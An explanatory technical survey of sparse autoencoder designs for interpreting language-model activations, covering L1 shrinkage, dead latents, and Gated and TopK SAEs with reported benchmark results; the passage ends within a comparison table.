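# Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders: their gains in sparsity and reconstruction, and whether those gains carried over to interpretability and downstream tasks

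## Sparse autoencoders and what the L1 penalty gets wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, mostly train SAEs on language models. A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers and transforms that vector layer by layer. These vectors are the activations. Trying to interpret them one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

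One explanation for such neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A vector with n entries has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But most concepts are absent from most text, so a model that tolerates a little overlap can give many more than n concepts a direction each, and the few concepts present on any one token will rarely collide. A single neuron then takes part in many directions at once and looks like a jumble. Two assumptions sit underneath this picture. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) they go by the names of the linear representation hypothesis (an activation is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each concept) and the sparsity hypothesis (only a few concepts are active on any input). If both hold, an activation x has the form

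x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c is a constant vector, the d's are far more numerous than the entries of x, and almost all of the weights f are zero on any given token. The assumptions may turn out to be false. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would still be a useful basis for studying a model, even if the model did part of its computing in some other way.

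Finding the weights means recovering a long vector from a short one, which is possible only because the long vector is nearly all zeros. Classical algorithms for this problem run a search for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several of them but chose the autoencoder, which needs only one pass and could handle their 8 billion training vectors. They also worried that a search might be too strong and recover structure that the language model itself cannot access.

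### The ReLU autoencoder and its loss

The SAE of 2023 has one hidden layer. Its encoder computes the weights and its decoder adds up the directions:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each hidden unit is called a latent. The value inside the brackets for each latent is its pre-activation, which the ReLU keeps if it is positive and sets to zero if it is negative. The columns of D are the directions, one per latent, and together they form the dictionary, whose width is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide on a layer of 512 neurons.

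Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. The researcher wants to keep the *number* of active latents small, but that number has no useful gradient, since it stays constant under a tiny change in the weights and then jumps. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute that gradient descent can minimize.

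The L1 penalty can be reduced without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so this rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

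### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the mean number of latents active on a token. An SAE with an L0 of 30 uses an average of 30 directions per token, whatever its width.

There are several ways to measure the other side of the bargain. Normalised error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error that one would make by always predicting the mean activation; 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the mean. It treats all parts of the activation alike, including parts that have no influence on the model's output. The remaining measures therefore put the reconstruction back into the language model in place of the original activation, let the model run on, and look at how well it predicts the next token. The increase in model loss is the plain difference in prediction loss with and without the swap. Loss recovered puts that difference on a scale:

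loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation (zero-ablation). A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

The percentage depends heavily on how much zeroing the activation harms the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained two SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. One reconstructs the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. At an L0 of 27.8, it raised the model's loss from 2.543 to 3.028, an increase of 0.486, but it scores 97% because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 19.59. The other reconstructs only what the layer's feed-forward block adds to the stream. At an L0 of 26.0, it raised the loss by 0.026, about a nineteenth as much, but it scores only 82% because removing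 that block does little harm. Scores from different places in a model are therefore not comparable, and an SAE that scores in the high nineties may still do considerable damage. Scores can also exceed 100%. At one attention site in layer 27, an SAE whose L0 rounds to 0.0 scored 121% because replacing the activation with a near-constant vector lowered the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between their text and the text on which Google had trained Gemma. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that zero-ablation is probably an especially bad baseline and that the percentage makes the SAE look better than it is.

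An SAE can reconstruct its input more accurately if it uses more latents per token, so sparsity trades off against reconstruction. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of one design at different values of λ and plot the reconstruction of each against its L0 to get a sparsity–reconstruction curve. Anthropic published the values below for three SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, all with 131,072 latents. The notes do not define how the error is normalised, but all three rows come from the same table.

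| λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The first SAE has the lowest error and the third is the sparsest, but neither is better overall, because all three are the same design at different settings. Suppose a rival design reaches an error of 0.12 at an L0 of 60. It has lower error than the second row but is less sparse, and it falls roughly on a straight line between the first two rows, so it is not an improvement. If it reached 0.12 at an L0 of 33 instead, it would beat the older design at that level of sparsity. A design that does so at every L0 is a Pareto improvement, which is what papers on new designs usually claim.

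λ is part of the training loss, so, as Anthropic notes, losses with different values of λ are not comparable. A single point on the plot is not much more reliable. In one of Anthropic's cases, training for twice as long with half the latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) advise training several SAEs of each design across L0 values from 20 to 200, because many other scores also vary with sparsity and an apparent gain may only reflect a different L0.

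### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. One latent is enough to see the consequence. Let the true activation be 1, let the decoder direction be correct and of length one, and let f be the latent's output. The loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The derivative of the loss, −2(1 − f) + λ, is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best output is 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 at the correct output f = 1. The SAE therefore reconstructs 1 as 0.5 even though a perfect reconstruction was available, and it gains no sparsity, because one latent is active either way. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage and is well known from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

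If the true strength is g instead of 1, the same calculation gives g − λ/2, or zero when g is smaller than λ/2. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every activation, stopping at zero. At λ = 1, a concept of strength 10 comes out as 9.5, one of strength 1 as 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 as zero.

To measure shrinkage in a real SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined the relative reconstruction bias γ: the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make their squared error as small as possible. It works out as

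γ = mean of ‖x̂‖² / mean of x̂·x

For the single latent with λ = 1, x̂ is 0.5 and x is 1, so γ = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing x̂ by 0.5 restores the original. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and shrinkage pushes γ below 1. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be simpler but misleading, because an imperfect SAE without shrinkage still misses part of x, so its reconstructions have a smaller mean squared length than the originals.

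In ReLU SAEs trained on the attention outputs of Gemma-7B's layer 20, γ was 0.715 at an L0 of 10.8 and 0.895 at an L0 of 330. Shrinkage is thus worst in the sparsest SAEs, where a person would have the fewest active latents to read.

Scaling the activations back up after training completely fixes the problem for the single latent. In a full SAE, however, the penalty also influences which directions the encoder and decoder learn, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that rescaling does not change those directions.

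### A latent that fires when it should not

In addition to shrinkage, these autoencoders have a problem that comes from the ReLU itself. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1.0 when its concept is present and 0.3 when the concept is absent. The 0.3 is leakage from other concepts, whose directions overlap slightly with the one this latent detects because there are more directions than dimensions. Ideally the latent would output 1.0 in the first case and 0 in the second.

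A plain ReLU passes both values because both are positive, so the latent also fires on tokens where the feature is absent, which raises L0. Training can remove this false positive by lowering the encoder bias by 0.3, but that also reduces the activation in the present case from 1.0 to 0.7. A separate threshold at 0.5 sets values below it to 0 and leaves values above it unchanged, so it removes the false positive without shrinking the true activation.

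| Encoder | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The second row also shows shrinkage, but in another way. By the formula above, an L1 coefficient of 0.6 would reduce an activation of 1.0 to 0.7.

Multiplying the encoder's output by 1/0.7 would fix the problem only if the concept always had the same strength. If it sometimes appears at 2.0, the lowered and rescaled latent outputs 1.7/0.7, or about 2.43, which is too high. This happens because a ReLU uses a single cut-off both to determine whether the latent fires and as the zero point for measuring its strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the same argument with a noisier toy model, in which the signal is spread around 0 when the concept is off and around 2 when it is on. With the cut-off at 0, the latent fires half the time when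 it should be silent, and with the cut-off at 1, it gives the wrong strength whenever it correctly fires. They say they had not tested the toy model empirically.

The L1 penalty does little to discourage such false positives. It is 0.3λ for the spurious activation and 1.0λ for the genuine one, whereas a penalty on the number of active latents would be the same for both. Weak activations are noisy in real latents too. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. When the latent's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script; when it was barely active, only 25% were. Some of those weak activations may have an unrecognised meaning, and a threshold would remove them along with the noise. It would also turn the latent off on tokens where the concept is present but faint.

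*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a diagram of this kind to motivate JumpReLU. All four designs of 2024 (Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK) add a threshold or selection step to the encoder.

### Dead latents and resampling

A dead latent is one that almost never activates. Once a latent's pre-activation is negative on every token, the ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so training can't improve the latent's own weights. The latent then takes up memory and computation while contributing nothing. An SAE can therefore have far fewer working latents than its nominal width. In one Gemma-7B residual-stream SAE at layer 20, 3.1% of the 196,608 latents were alive, or about 6,100. An otherwise similar run with the same λ and a learning rate of 0.00075 instead of 0.001 kept 36% alive. In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call latent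 death unpredictable and report finding few patterns in which runs it affected.

Before 2024 the usual remedy for dead latents was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues introduced. In a training run of a million steps, they paused at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 to find latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They then computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent with probability proportional to the squared loss, which favoured badly reconstructed inputs. They scaled the drawn input to length one and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. For the encoder direction, they scaled the same vector to a fifth of the average length of the living latents' encoder vectors, and they set the encoder bias to zero. The small scale makes the revived latent fire only weakly at first, and only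 on inputs like the one drawn for it. Finally, they cleared the optimiser's stored statistics for the altered weights.

This resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone or restarting them at random. But it caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. A count of dead latents also doesn't capture all of the waste. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. Whether such latents count as dead depends on the cut-off.

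By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped resampling. It used the length-weighted penalty, raised λ from zero over the first 5% of training, and made other changes to initialisation and optimisation. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, meaning they had not activated for 10 million samples. Anthropic still listed shrinkage as something to improve. Because the training recipe changed, any claim that a new design beats the ReLU SAE depends on whether the baseline is the 2023 version or the April 2024 version.

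### Perfect reconstruction without an explanation

None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would. They tried the total information needed to describe the data using the dictionary, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones. They instead used a combination of reading latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers.

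Karvonen and colleagues regard the sparsity–reconstruction curve as "necessary but not sufficient". A dictionary can score perfectly on both measures without making the activations any easier to understand. If its width were unlimited, it could have one direction for every activation vector that the language model can produce. Each token would then need exactly one latent, so L0 would be 1, the error would be zero and loss recovered would be 100%. But the dictionary would only be a list of the activations, and no latent would stand for something that two different activations have in common. Real dictionaries have a finite width, so they can go only part of the way towards this. Anthropic found that its loss fell consistently as it widened its dictionaries, but the loss can fall whether the added latents stand for new concepts or only for narrower slices of the data.

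## Gated sparse autoencoders, April 2024

A ReLU encoder uses one number to determine both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty is needed to limit how many latents fire, but its only effect on their strength is to shrink it. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Gated SAE, which uses separate encoder paths to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly, and penalises only the first.

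### Two paths through the encoder

The gate path computes a pre-activation π for each latent, and the encoder uses only its sign. The magnitude path computes a size m in the same way as an ordinary ReLU encoder:

π = W_gate(x − c) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − c) + b_mag)

f = m where π > 0, and 0 elsewhere

The decoder stays as it was, x̂ = Df + c.

The latent in the earlier example has a signal of 1.0 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. With a gate bias of −0.5 and a magnitude bias of 0, the gate values are 0.5 and −0.2. The gate opens only when the concept is present, and the magnitude path then passes on the full 1.0.

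Two separate encoder matrices would make the whole SAE 50% larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by letting both paths use the same directions. Row i of the magnitude matrix is row i of the gate matrix multiplied by a positive number:

W_mag,i = exp(r_mag,i) · W_gate,i

Here r_mag is a learned vector with one entry per latent. A Gated SAE therefore has only two parameters per latent, the scale and the second bias, that a ReLU SAE of the same width lacks. With the weights tied this way, the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold activation called JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues based their next design on that activation three months later.

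### Why the loss has three terms

The gate outputs either 0 or 1 for each latent. A tiny change in the gate's weights almost never flips this output, so its gradient is zero. The natural loss for this architecture, reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the gate's output, therefore provides no gradient for improving the gate's decisions. With tied weights, the reconstruction error still trains the shared directions through the magnitude path, but this gradient doesn't account for latents switching on or off. The gate bias, which sets the threshold, gets no gradient at all.

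Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to ReLU(π), the positive part of the gate's pre-activation before the step. This has a gradient, but on its own it only pushes downwards. The cheapest solution would be a gate that never opens. A third term supplies the opposite pressure by measuring how well ReLU(π) itself would reconstruct the activation:

loss = ‖x − (Df + c)‖² + λ · (sum of ReLU(π)) + ‖x − (D′ReLU(π) + c′)‖²

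D′ and c′ are frozen copies of the decoder's weights and bias. They have the same values as D and c, but the third term cannot change them.

The last two terms train the gate with the loss of an ordinary ReLU SAE. The gate therefore learns to detect concepts as the 2023 encoder did, and its values shrink in the same way. The shrinkage does little harm because the main reconstruction uses only the sign of these values. In the one-latent example, with a true activation of 1 and λ = 1, the sum of the last two terms is smallest at π = 0.5, the same shrunken value as before. With both biases at zero, the magnitude path can double this value by learning exp(r_mag) = 2. The latent then outputs 1, and the first term is zero.

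The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it cannot change the dictionary. If this term could update the decoder, the decoder would have to fit the gate's shrunken values as well as the correct magnitudes, and the L1 penalty would bias the directions the decoder learns. The penalty still has some effect on the magnitude path, since the two paths share their encoder directions, but it sends no gradient to the scales, the magnitude biases or the decoder.

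The third term requires running the decoder twice, which raises the compute for each training update by 50%. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of it is spent running the language model to produce activations or reading stored ones from disk. The third term is not needed after training, and a Gated SAE then takes about as much compute to run as a ReLU SAE of the same width.

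### Half as many active latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and ReLU SAEs on three language models. In the single-layer GELU-1L, they trained SAEs on the neurons of the feed-forward block, the closest match to the experiments of Bricken and colleagues. They also trained SAEs on five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B, at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. At every site they varied λ to trace the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. To compensate for the extra compute that Gated SAEs need, they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents, in most cases 196,608 compared with 131,072.

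At many sites, the Gated SAE recovered the same share of the loss with about half the L0. The table pairs runs from the paper that recovered nearly the same share of the loss. The last column gives the percentage of live latents.

| Site | Loss recovered, Gated / ReLU | L0, Gated / ReLU | Alive, Gated / ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B layer 16, feed-forward | 78.41% / 78.44% | 38.3 / 79.8 | 98.7% / 99.8% |
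| Gemma-7B layer 20, attention | 85.85% / 85.95% | 14.8 / 32.6 | 92.1% / 95.1% |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, attention | 92.72% / 92.52% | 55.2 / 97.3 | 97.7% / 95.7% |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, residual stream | 97.14% / 97.15% | 12.3 / 27.8 | 97.5% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B layer 6, residual stream | 97.83% / 97.90% | 4.3 / 25.4 | 97.5% / 38.9% |

In the first four rows, most latents are alive in both SAEs, and the ReLU SAE needs between 1.8 and 2.3 times as many active latents. The sixfold difference in the last row is less informative because only about 76,000 of the ReLU SAE's latents were alive, compared with about 128,000 of the Gated SAE's. The ReLU dictionary was meant to be 50% wider but was effectively much narrower. Every ReLU run at that site lost more than 60% of its latents. Perhaps gating keeps latents alive, but the two designs also used different learning rates and scaled the error term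 differently, so we can't tell from these runs whether gating made the difference.

A fair comparison also depends on the width of the baseline. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper, adds that the gap is even larger against ReLU SAEs of equal width. The comparison with wider baselines is the stricter test, at least where the extra latents stay alive.

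Gated SAEs improved on ReLU SAEs at all but one of Gemma-7B's feed-forward and residual-stream sites, according to an appendix to the April paper, though the main text of the conference version claims an improvement at every site. The individual runs suggest that the exception is the feed-forward output of layer 27, where the ReLU SAE recovered 95.05% of the loss and the Gated SAE 94.14% at an L0 of about 20. Training had largely failed for both designs at this site, with no run keeping more than about 6% of its latents alive.

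The baseline may also have been weak, because it followed the 2023 recipe rather than the improved one that Anthropic published in April 2024. In June 2024 Anthropic ran its own comparison and found that Gated SAEs had clearly lower squared error than its standard L1-trained SAEs at a given L0. By then it had put more work into optimising the standard SAEs than the Gated ones, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain this result. Anthropic used the length-weighted form of the penalty for its Gated SAEs, and the DeepMind team also found that a loss of this kind removes the need for resampling. Anthropic asked readers to treat its findings as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

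Anthropic's comparison also shows that two SAEs with nearly the same L0 can use their dictionaries quite differently. The Gated SAE had an L0 of 37 and the standard SAE 38, but 4,998 of the Gated SAE's latents fired on more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 of the standard SAE's. The difference did not extend to the most frequent latents, since 8 in the Gated SAE and 13 in the standard one fired on more than one token in a hundred.

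### Shrinkage

The Gated SAE removes shrinkage. On the attention output of Gemma-7B's layer 20, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a γ of 0.997 for a Gated SAE at an L0 of 10.1, compared with 0.715 for the ReLU SAE at an L0 of 10.8. All their Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B had a γ between 0.985 and 1.012. In GELU-1L, γ stayed near 1 for the Gated SAEs at every λ but fell for the ReLU SAEs as λ rose.

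A few runs on Gemma-7B's residual stream instead produced reconstructions that were too long (γ above 1). One Gated SAE at layer 6, trained with a very weak penalty, had a γ of 2.56, and one ReLU SAE at layer 20 had a γ of 2.179. An L1 penalty cannot produce values like these, so they look like training failures rather than a new kind of bias.

### Where the gain comes from

Correcting the shrinkage of latent magnitudes reduces reconstruction error even if nothing else improves, so a Gated SAE could have a much lower squared error than a ReLU SAE while using essentially the same dictionary directions. Anthropic raised this concern in its June notes. Such an improvement would be much less useful to anyone who wants to interpret the latents.

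Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether correcting shrinkage explains the gain, in an experiment they call "rescale and shift". They trained ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L with the same width as the Gated SAEs, froze them, and then learned a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude, equivalent to r_mag and b_mag. The adjusted SAE has the same architecture as a Gated SAE and no longer has shrinkage, but it keeps the encoder and decoder directions learned under the L1 penalty. It performed slightly better than before the adjustment, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from learning better directions.

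Three further ablations, also on GELU-1L, changed one part of the Gated SAE at a time:

- Unfreezing the decoder in the third term made performance worse. This supports the idea that the L1 penalty damages the dictionary when it can reach it.
- Removing r_mag, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, caused a slight drop.
- Untying the two encoder matrices gave the SAE many more parameters but no improvement, and performance even fell slightly.

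The paper sums up these results by calling every key part necessary for strong performance, which overstates the importance of r_mag, since the SAE did almost as well without it. Tying the matrices exposes the magnitude path's directions to the L1 penalty, but using separate matrices didn't help, which suggests that this exposure doesn't hurt performance much.

"Better directions" could mean better encoder directions, better decoder directions or both. To test the decoder alone, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders of their trained SAEs and ran gradient pursuit on each activation instead. Gradient pursuit is a search algorithm that picks latents from the dictionary step by step and sets their strengths. It is much more powerful than an SAE encoder, so the result mostly reflects the quality of the dictionary.

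Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. But the best ReLU dictionary, from a weakly penalized SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. ReLU dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 of around 100 also did better than those from SAEs with an L0 of around 10, even when the search could use only 10 latents. So a strong L1 penalty seems to harm the dictionary, and gating avoids much of this harm. The larger difference appears to be in the encoder, since the Gated encoder came closer to the performance of the search than the ReLU encoder did.

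### Weak activations and other objections

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a simpler fix might close part of the gap between ReLU and Gated SAEs. The weak activations that a ReLU lets through count fully towards L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, so they could be set to zero after training with little loss of accuracy. For example, if 20 of a ReLU SAE's 60 active latents were this weak, pruning them would lower its L0 to 40. It would then use a third more latents than a Gated SAE with an L0 of 30, rather than twice as many. The real proportion of weak latents is unknown because they did not try pruning.

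The rescale-and-shift experiment does not resolve this objection. It corrects the size of each activation but does not change which latents fire in the baseline, so its weak activations are still there. The remaining gap could therefore come partly from the Gated SAE's better thresholds rather than entirely from its directions. Pruned ReLU SAEs would have been a useful additional baseline. The search experiment has a similar weakness, because weak activations may inflate the L0 used to label each ReLU dictionary.

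"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" also examines whether the gated encoder is too flexible. The encoder contains a step function and language models do not, so a Gated SAE might reconstruct activations in a way that has no counterpart in the model's own computation. The paper reports no sign of overfitting on held-out text, and in a small blinded study human raters judged the latents of Gated and standard SAEs about equally interpretable. Neither result establishes that the latents are variables the model uses. The step function also causes problems for integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each latent matters to an output by adding up gradients along a path. The gradients do not register the jump at the step.

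### Signed latents

All latents described so far have outputs of zero or more. If a model represents "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as opposite ends of one direction, an SAE with such latents needs two of them. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon Web Services, let one latent take either sign. If every concept had an opposite, this would halve the number of latents needed. A latent's output is positive when the gate's pre-activation is above an upper threshold, negative when it is below a lower one, and zero in between. The loss has the same three terms as the Gated SAE's, adapted to both signs.

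They tested this at three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents reconstructed about as well as Gated SAEs with 32,768. Across the six sites, the difference in the share of variance explained ranged from −0.008 to +0.022, and the fraction of dead latents was 0.35 to 0.82 lower in the sign-aware SAEs.

On Pythia-1B's feed-forward output, the sign-aware and Gated SAEs both reached 75% loss recovered, but 0.4% of latents were dead in the sign-aware SAE and 73.2% in the Gated one. The sign-aware SAE therefore had almost twice as many working latents, about 16,300 against 8,800, despite its nominally smaller dictionary. When both designs had a nominal width of 16,384, the sign-aware SAE reconstructed better on both feed-forward outputs, slightly worse on both attention outputs and about equally well on the residual streams. It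 had fewer dead latents at five of the six sites.

Wieciech and colleagues also ran an ablation that was missing in 2024. When they removed the auxiliary reconstruction term, 98% of latents died, L0 fell to about 2 and loss recovered dropped to 27%, close to what one would expect from a gate that receives only the sparsity penalty. Letting the positive and negative sides have different scales made practically no difference.

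Training was less reliable at the full width of 32,768. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, some runs collapsed, and their reconstructions were far less accurate than simply predicting the mean activation. The collapses began when the thresholds, which were held fixed early in training, became trainable. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented them.

In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between the positive and negative sides of a signed latent, or between pairs of nearly opposite latents in ordinary Gated SAEs. Changing a signed latent's value did push the model's output in opposite directions, while changing pairs of separate latents did not. Wieciech and colleagues therefore describe the second sign mainly as a way to get more capacity out of each latent.

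## TopK sparse autoencoders, June 2024

Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but remove most of its effect on activation magnitudes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, and the main training loss is reconstruction error alone. They used this design to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. OpenAI published the result on 6 June in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024).

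The selection rule dates from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which used it to learn features for classification from small images of handwritten digits and toys.

### Keeping the k largest

The decoder is the same as before, and the encoder and loss become simpler:

f = TopK(W(x − c))

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose five latents have pre-activations of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 on some token, and k is 2. The encoder outputs 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. This has the same effect as a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, except that with TopK the threshold varies by token. The latent at 0.3, which might only be picking up leakage from other concepts, is set to zero, and the two active latents keep their full values. If only one concept had been present, the leakage would have ranked second and been kept.

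TopK SAEs let researchers set L0 directly by choosing k. With an L1 penalty, a researcher has to try several values of λ to find one that gives an L0 of about 32, whereas a TopK SAE with k = 32 has that L0 from the first step of training. This makes it much easier to compare SAEs at equal sparsity. In their code, Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU after the selection, so a token could have fewer than k active latents. In practice, the k largest pre-activations were almost always positive, and the ReLU made no visible difference to training.

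Removing the penalty also removes the cause of shrinkage. In the earlier one-latent example, only the error term (1 − f)² remains, which is smallest at the correct value, f = 1. An SAE also can no longer lower its loss by halving its activations and doubling its decoder directions. Gao and colleagues still rescale every decoder direction to length one after each training step, but only because this slightly reduces the error.

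TopK's selection step, like the gate in a Gated SAE, has no useful gradient. But TopK has no threshold to learn, so it doesn't need the Gated SAE's extra loss terms. The reconstruction error trains the weights of the k selected latents, and the selection changes as those weights change.

Picking the largest pre-activations does not always pick the right latents. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which it does. Let x be an exact sum of k dictionary directions of length one, with strengths between z_min and z_max, and let the encoder be the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent detects the same direction it writes. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two directions. The k largest pre-activations then belong to the correct latents whenever

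kμ ≤ z_min / (2·z_max)

The other concepts on a token can change a latent's pre-activation by at most kμ·z_max. A correct latent therefore has a pre-activation of at least z_min − kμ·z_max, and a wrong one has at most kμ·z_max.

The condition for this guarantee is too strict for SAEs on language models. With 32 latents of equal strength, no two directions could overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, and any set of 32,768 directions in that space must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.036. But the condition covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. Much of it usually cancels, so TopK can select well without the guarantee.

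### Two remedies for dead latents

A ReLU latent receives a gradient whenever its pre-activation is positive. A TopK latent must also rank among the k largest, perhaps out of millions, so it can die even if its pre-activation is often positive. Makhzani and Frey saw this happen on handwritten digits with k = 15. Early in training, each group of similar images became attached to a few hidden units, and the remaining units received no gradient from then on. They solved this by starting with k = 100, lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and holding it there.

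Gao and colleagues kept k constant and made two other changes. The first was to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They drew random decoder directions of length one and pointed each latent's encoder direction the same way. Each latent therefore starts out responding to inputs that resemble what it adds to the reconstruction, so it is useful as soon as it is active. The encoder and decoder weights can then diverge during training. In an SAE with about 128,000 latents on GPT-2 small, this initialisation substantially reduced the reconstruction error. Anthropic had independently published the same initialisation in April.

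The second change is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents a gradient. At each training step:

1. The SAE reconstructs the activation as usual, leaving an error e = x − x̂.
2. The training code flags every latent that has not activated in the last 10 million tokens as dead.
3. It takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decodes them into an estimate ê of the error.
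4. It adds ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

AuxK thus trains dead latents to represent whatever the live ones miss. As their pre-activations rise on the relevant tokens, some of them should start to rank among the k largest and rejoin the main reconstruction. Unlike the resampling of 2023, AuxK acts continuously. It adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues describe it as similar to "ghost grads", which Anthropic published in January 2024. At large scale the auxiliary loss very occasionally became undefined, and they then set it to zero.

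In tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of latents were dead when no remedy was used. AuxK and the transpose initialisation together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues report that AuxK eliminated almost all dead latents by the end of training.

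In the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, 7% of latents were dead, or about 1.1 million. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a 34-million-latent SAE from Anthropic, in which about 65% of latents were dead by the same 10-million-token cut-off, leaving 12 million alive. The two SAEs also differ in design and language model, so this isn't a controlled test of the remedies.

The GPT-4 SAE had few dead latents but was still a poor substitute for the original activations. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions, its prediction loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but they prefer the compute comparison because loss recovered uses zero-ablation as its baseline, which is too easy to beat. They trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens and ran out of compute before it converged.

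### Comparison with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU SAEs, Gated SAEs and ProLU, a design that Glen Taggart proposed earlier in 2024. ProLU sets every value below a learned positive threshold to zero and trains the threshold with a substitute gradient. Gao and colleagues tried two such gradients.

| What they measured | Model | Width | L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
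| Normalised error at each L0 | Not named | 32,768 | Varied | TopK beats ReLU and ProLU, comparable to Gated |
| Normalised error at each width | Not named | Varied | 128 | Error falls faster with width for TopK than for ReLU |
| Increase in model loss at each L0 | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 131,072 | Varied | TopK beats all others |
| Increase in model loss at a given error | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Varied | 128 | TopK beats all others |

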